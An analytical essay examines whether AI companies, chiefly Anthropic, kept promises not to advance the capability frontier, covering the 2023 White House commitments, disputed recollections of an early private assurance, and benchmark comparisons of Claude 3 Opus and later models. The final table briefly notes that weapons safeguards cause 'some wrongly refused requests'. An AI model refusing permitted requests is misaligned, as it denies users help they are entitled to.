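When eight more companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) in September, the wording changed to cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company." Several of the new signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, weren't competing to build the strongest general model, so the July wording might never have applied to them. The September wording is also easier to apply, because a company only needs to know about its own models.

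The September wording could still be weaker than the July wording for a leader with a secret model. In the invented example from the beginning, Lab A has a public model at 60 and an unreleased one at 70, and its rival's best public model is at 65. If Lab A then releases a model at 66, the July wording applies because 66 is higher than the score of any released model. Under the September wording, Lab A could argue that the release is outside the scope because it had already "produced" a model at 70.

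Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The 16 signers, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60%.

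The scores depend on what companies publish, so a company could keep its word and still score low. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, but a company may have good reasons not to publish how it detects theft by its staff. A high score doesn't prove that the promise had any effect, because a company may have been red-teaming its models anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything.

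The scores also apply to companies, not individual models. A company could earn the point for red-teaming without showing that it had tested every model above the frontier, so the part of the promise that depends on the frontier went largely unexamined in two years of public records.

### What Anthropic wrote and what people remember

People have argued most about Anthropic's early promise, although nobody in the dispute has produced a published text of it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to avoid a scenario in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It also wrote that some safety research requires models near the frontier. The statement sets out an aim and a tension in it, but puts no limit on what Anthropic may release.

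At first, Anthropic's conduct was consistent with holding back. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and didn't release it until March 2023. It said it began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. The delay included the months when OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off a rush among AI companies. But Anthropic described this as a decision about one model, not as a rule for later ones.

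Amodei spoke in similar terms in interviews. On one podcast he said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations', and that it should do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In a 2023 interview he said that Anthropic hadn't caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, but that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". He didn't say that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind, though listeners could reasonably have inferred it.

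The firmer versions of the promise come from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give outsiders access only to second-best models and catch up only after somebody else had raised the public level. A later critic of the company reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

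Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, wrote that he never got the impression, before or after joining, that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art. Senior staff talked about thinking carefully before releases, but it was always clear to him that they were discussing strategy, not making commitments. He thought the rumour began as an honest miscommunication and grew as people passed it on. One critic replied that another Anthropic employee had called the idea widespread in 2022, but Hubinger disputed that account of what the employee had said.

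That several people independently remember something similar makes it likely that Amodei said something reassuring. It is weaker evidence of his exact words. Branwen wrote his account about 17 months after the conversation, when Moskovitz's version was already circulating, and a listener can easily remember a plan as a promise. The recollections also differ on a point that turned out to matter:

| Version | Evidence | Would a slight lead break it? | Would a large lead break it? |
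|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid speeding up dangerous deployment | Anthropic's published statement | No | Only if it had that effect |
| Don't "meaningfully" advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz's recollection | No | Yes |
| Release only second-best models | Branwen's recollection | Yes | Yes |

In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Critics thought this was incompatible with a promise to stay behind. Branwen disagreed. He argued that a company could train the best model and sell only the second best, and that its hidden lead would discourage anyone from competing. His reading is logically sound, though it's hard to imagine investors putting billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell the best product. If he is right, the promise applied only to the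 public frontier, and Anthropic was free to advance its internal one as fast as it could.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic released three models called Claude 3. It announced that the strongest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Critics replied that Anthropic had misled people, either by letting them believe it wouldn't advance the frontier or by falsely claiming that Opus led it.

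Some defenders answered that Anthropic had made no promise, and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which allowed it to build more capable models as long as its safeguards kept up. Critics accepted that the policy permitted advancing the frontier, but objected that it was equally compatible with staying behind, and that Anthropic hadn't told anyone its position had changed. At a later gathering, some employees told one of these critics that staying behind was never an explicit commitment, though the company might have been generally trying to do so a couple of years earlier. If so, Anthropic had been holding back and stopped without announcing it.

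Another defence was that the advance was slight. One commenter noted that apart from the science test GPQA, Opus did little better than GPT-4, and that it did worse than the version of GPT-4 OpenAI had released in November 2023. On this view, the announcement was ordinary marketing. A critic answered that nobody can hold a company to its word if its public statements don't count as evidence, and that the time to object is when the company claims to have taken the lead. That seems right as a rule of enforcement, because a company that doesn't want critics to treat a release as an advance can avoid advertising it as one.

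Others defended the release itself, arguing that if OpenAI had the only leading model, it could expect high profits and attract most of the investment in AI. If there were several comparable companies, investors would divide their money among them and expect lower profits from each. In an informal poll on the forum where much of the debate took place, most respondents thought the release had not increased the risk from AI.

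The argument assumes that a new competitor divides a fixed amount of investment. But a close race may attract more total investment and make each company hurry. Amodei himself suggested something like this in 2023, when he said Google's reaction to that winter's events might matter ten times more than anything else. A release can also break a promise even if it is harmless or beneficial. If a company may set a promise aside whenever it judges a release to be good overall, outsiders can rely on nothing more than the company's judgement.

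### Measuring Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4

Whether Opus advanced the frontier depends first on which version of GPT-4 it is compared with. In its launch table, Anthropic used the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. The table below shows three of those results. The last column converts each of Opus's leads to a capability index scale, using the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The conversion assumes a slope of 0.1 for every benchmark and corrects the two multiple-choice tests for guessing.

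| Benchmark | Original GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 35.7% | 50.4% | 11 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4% | 86.8% | 0.4 |

Opus was ahead of the original GPT-4 on all three measures. Its lead was negligible in general knowledge and very large in science, so someone could call the advance slight or meaningful depending on which result they cited. Opus came out about a year after GPT-4, and the middle lead of 5 points is a little under a year of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning.

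But the original GPT-4 was no longer OpenAI's best public model. In a note under its table, Anthropic acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo after optimising the prompts. Opus therefore had no clear lead over the best public model on these benchmarks. It might have led if both models had been given equally good prompts, but the launch table can't show that.

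Epoch's index wasn't available at the time because Epoch introduced it the following year. Using it to judge the release in retrospect would mean comparing Opus with GPT-4 Turbo and allowing for the error in both scores. For the early reasoning models, that error was around two points either way, so a one-point lead would not settle the question. Epoch AI also warns that developers may publish the results that make their models look good, and it adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit the bias. An index score for Opus that relied heavily on the launch table would reflect Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

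Epoch's index excludes rankings based on human votes, so those rankings provide separate evidence. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In late March 2024, about three weeks after its release, Opus passed GPT-4 Turbo to take first place by about two points. On the ranking's chess-style scale, a two-point lead means that people would prefer Opus in 50.3% of direct comparisons. OpenAI regained first place in April with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo.

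Opus was therefore an advance in people's votes if any lead counts, but not if the promise allows even a small margin. Together the measures give these verdicts on the two private versions of the promise:

| Version | If the original GPT-4 was the frontier | If GPT-4 Turbo was the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Release only second-best models | Broken | Narrowly broken by votes, unclear on benchmarks |
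| Don't "meaningfully" advance the frontier | Probably broken | Probably kept |

GPT-4 Turbo is the better reference, since customers could already use it. By that standard, Anthropic probably kept the promise as Moskovitz remembers it but may have broken it as Branwen remembers it. Under either version, critics could fairly complain that Anthropic's announcement advertised a lead that its evidence didn't clearly support.

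### From Claude 3 to the autumn of 2026

Anthropic soon had a clearer lead. On Anthropic's own index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, three points above OpenAI's GPT-4o, released a month earlier. That lead is hard to reconcile with a policy of releasing only second-best models, although Anthropic published those scores much later. Anthropic didn't lead continuously after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 140.5, two points below o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

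By 2026 the company was describing its lead as part of its strategy. It held back Mythos that spring to wait for stronger safeguards, not for a rival to catch up.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. A week later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), cited three sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before selling shares to the public. Anthropic declined to comment.

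The report describes competitive pressure on Anthropic. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, users had just spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. One source said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of its decision. The report is good evidence that competition influenced the timing, but it gives no evidence that Anthropic shortened its tests.

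On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the company's first release since it called for pacing, and reports that the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model beforehand. The model also scored best of any so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour.

Whether Opus 5.5 advanced the frontier is unclear even from Anthropic's own description. The announcement calls it "the new leading model" but also puts it at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Others were equally divided:

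| Source | Comparison | Advance on the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | Level with Fable 5.1 on most work | No, or slight |
| Press reports of the launch | Anthropic's "most powerful" model, ahead of Fable 5.1 on key tests | Yes, for Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis index | First place | Yes |
| Epoch's index | 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable | Probably not |

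The press row combines Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which repeats Anthropic's description of the model, with Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). The source for the model's first place on the Artificial Analysis index is a technology blog, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which is weaker evidence than Artificial Analysis's own page would be.

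Anthropic broke no written promise with this release, because the September essay had committed it only to embedded evaluators. But readers who took "we must slow the pace" to describe what Anthropic would do next had reason to be surprised. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than a dozen models in about a month that autumn, and that Anthropic was preparing another. A count of releases exaggerates the pace, since many new models are cheaper or smaller versions of existing ones.

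The next big release advanced the frontier more clearly. Eight weeks after the essay, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch's index by about four months of progress at the recent rate. Three weeks later, Anthropic announced its pause on general release and its six-week delay in training. Constantin reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. These are real sacrifices, though a company loses less by pausing its releases just after taking the lead than while trailing.

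### How the promises weakened

The early assurance was never written down, so each side could defend the version it remembered, and Anthropic never had to announce that the policy had ended. Its critics still can't establish when the policy changed. Some say it was around the release of ChatGPT, and others say it was with the September 2023 scaling policy or Claude 3. By contrast, anyone can compare the two White House documents to see what changed between July and September 2023.

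The lack of an agreed measure was a separate problem. The July commitments were in writing, but each signer could decide for itself whether a model was "overall more powerful", and an outsider who disagreed had no test to cite. The word "meaningfully" in Moskovitz's version is just as open to interpretation, because it could mean a lead of one point or ten. The company that made the promise also had the most detailed scores.

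The wording then moved by small steps:

| Date | Anthropic's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Release only second-best models | Branwen's recollection |
| 2023 | "Stay on the frontier" | Amodei, in an interview |
| March 2024 | "Leading the frontier of general intelligence" | Claude 3 announcement |
| September 2026 | "Advances the frontier" | Safety report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

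Staying level with the frontier is far less stable than staying behind it. A company takes months to build a model and has to guess how good its rivals' models will be when it finishes. Suppose two companies' best models both score 100, and each company expects the other's next model to score 105. If each aims only to stay level, both will train models that score 105, and whichever finishes first will advance the frontier by five points. A company that aims to be five points behind has some room for error.

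A promise is weaker when it depends on what rivals do, even if everyone remembers it the same way. According to Branwen, Anthropic promised to wait for someone else to raise the public level and then catch up. It could have kept that promise while releasing increasingly dangerous models, as long as another company went first. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's current policy have a similar weakness, although they are in writing.

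### Promises that held

Anthropic's original pause commitment was written down and had a clear measure, but Anthropic dropped it anyway. It did so on a known date and published its reasons, which gave critics something definite to contest.

Anthropic has kept some narrower promises so far. Under the same policy, it activated its protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 without proof that a model had crossed the danger threshold. In October 2026 it began to give METR the embedded access it had promised in September. It will take longer to judge whether that access is as broad and lasting as Amodei promised.

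| Promise | In writing? | Can outsiders see whether the company kept it? | Main cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the frontier | No | Only with an agreed measure | Losing customers to better models | Ended without an announcement |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Testing, security and reporting | Public evidence for about half, on average |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Yes | Partly | Stopping training or withdrawing a model | Dropped openly in 2026 |
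| Stronger weapons safeguards | Yes | Mostly | Extra computing and some wrongly refused requests | Kept since May 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, if the evaluators may speak | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Begun within about five weeks |

The promises that companies kept were written down and involved an action that outsiders could at least partly observe. Keeping them also required much less sacrifice than staying behind the frontier or stopping would have, which may be the better explanation. There are only a handful of cases, most of them from one company, so they can't show which explanation is right. The delayed release of the first Claude is the best example of restraint that required a significant sacrifice, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT, but it had made no public promise to wait. Its leaders' intentions were enough in 2022, when Anthropic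 was a small company with no product to defend.

The 14-day wait is in writing and is a fairly small burden, but so far outsiders have no way to see whether Anthropic is keeping it. The rule was five days old on 5 December, so no wait that began under it could have finished by then. The first test of the rule will be the next model Anthropic finishes. Because pretraining of the next generation has been postponed, that could be an existing model after another round of reinforcement learning, which the rule may not cover.
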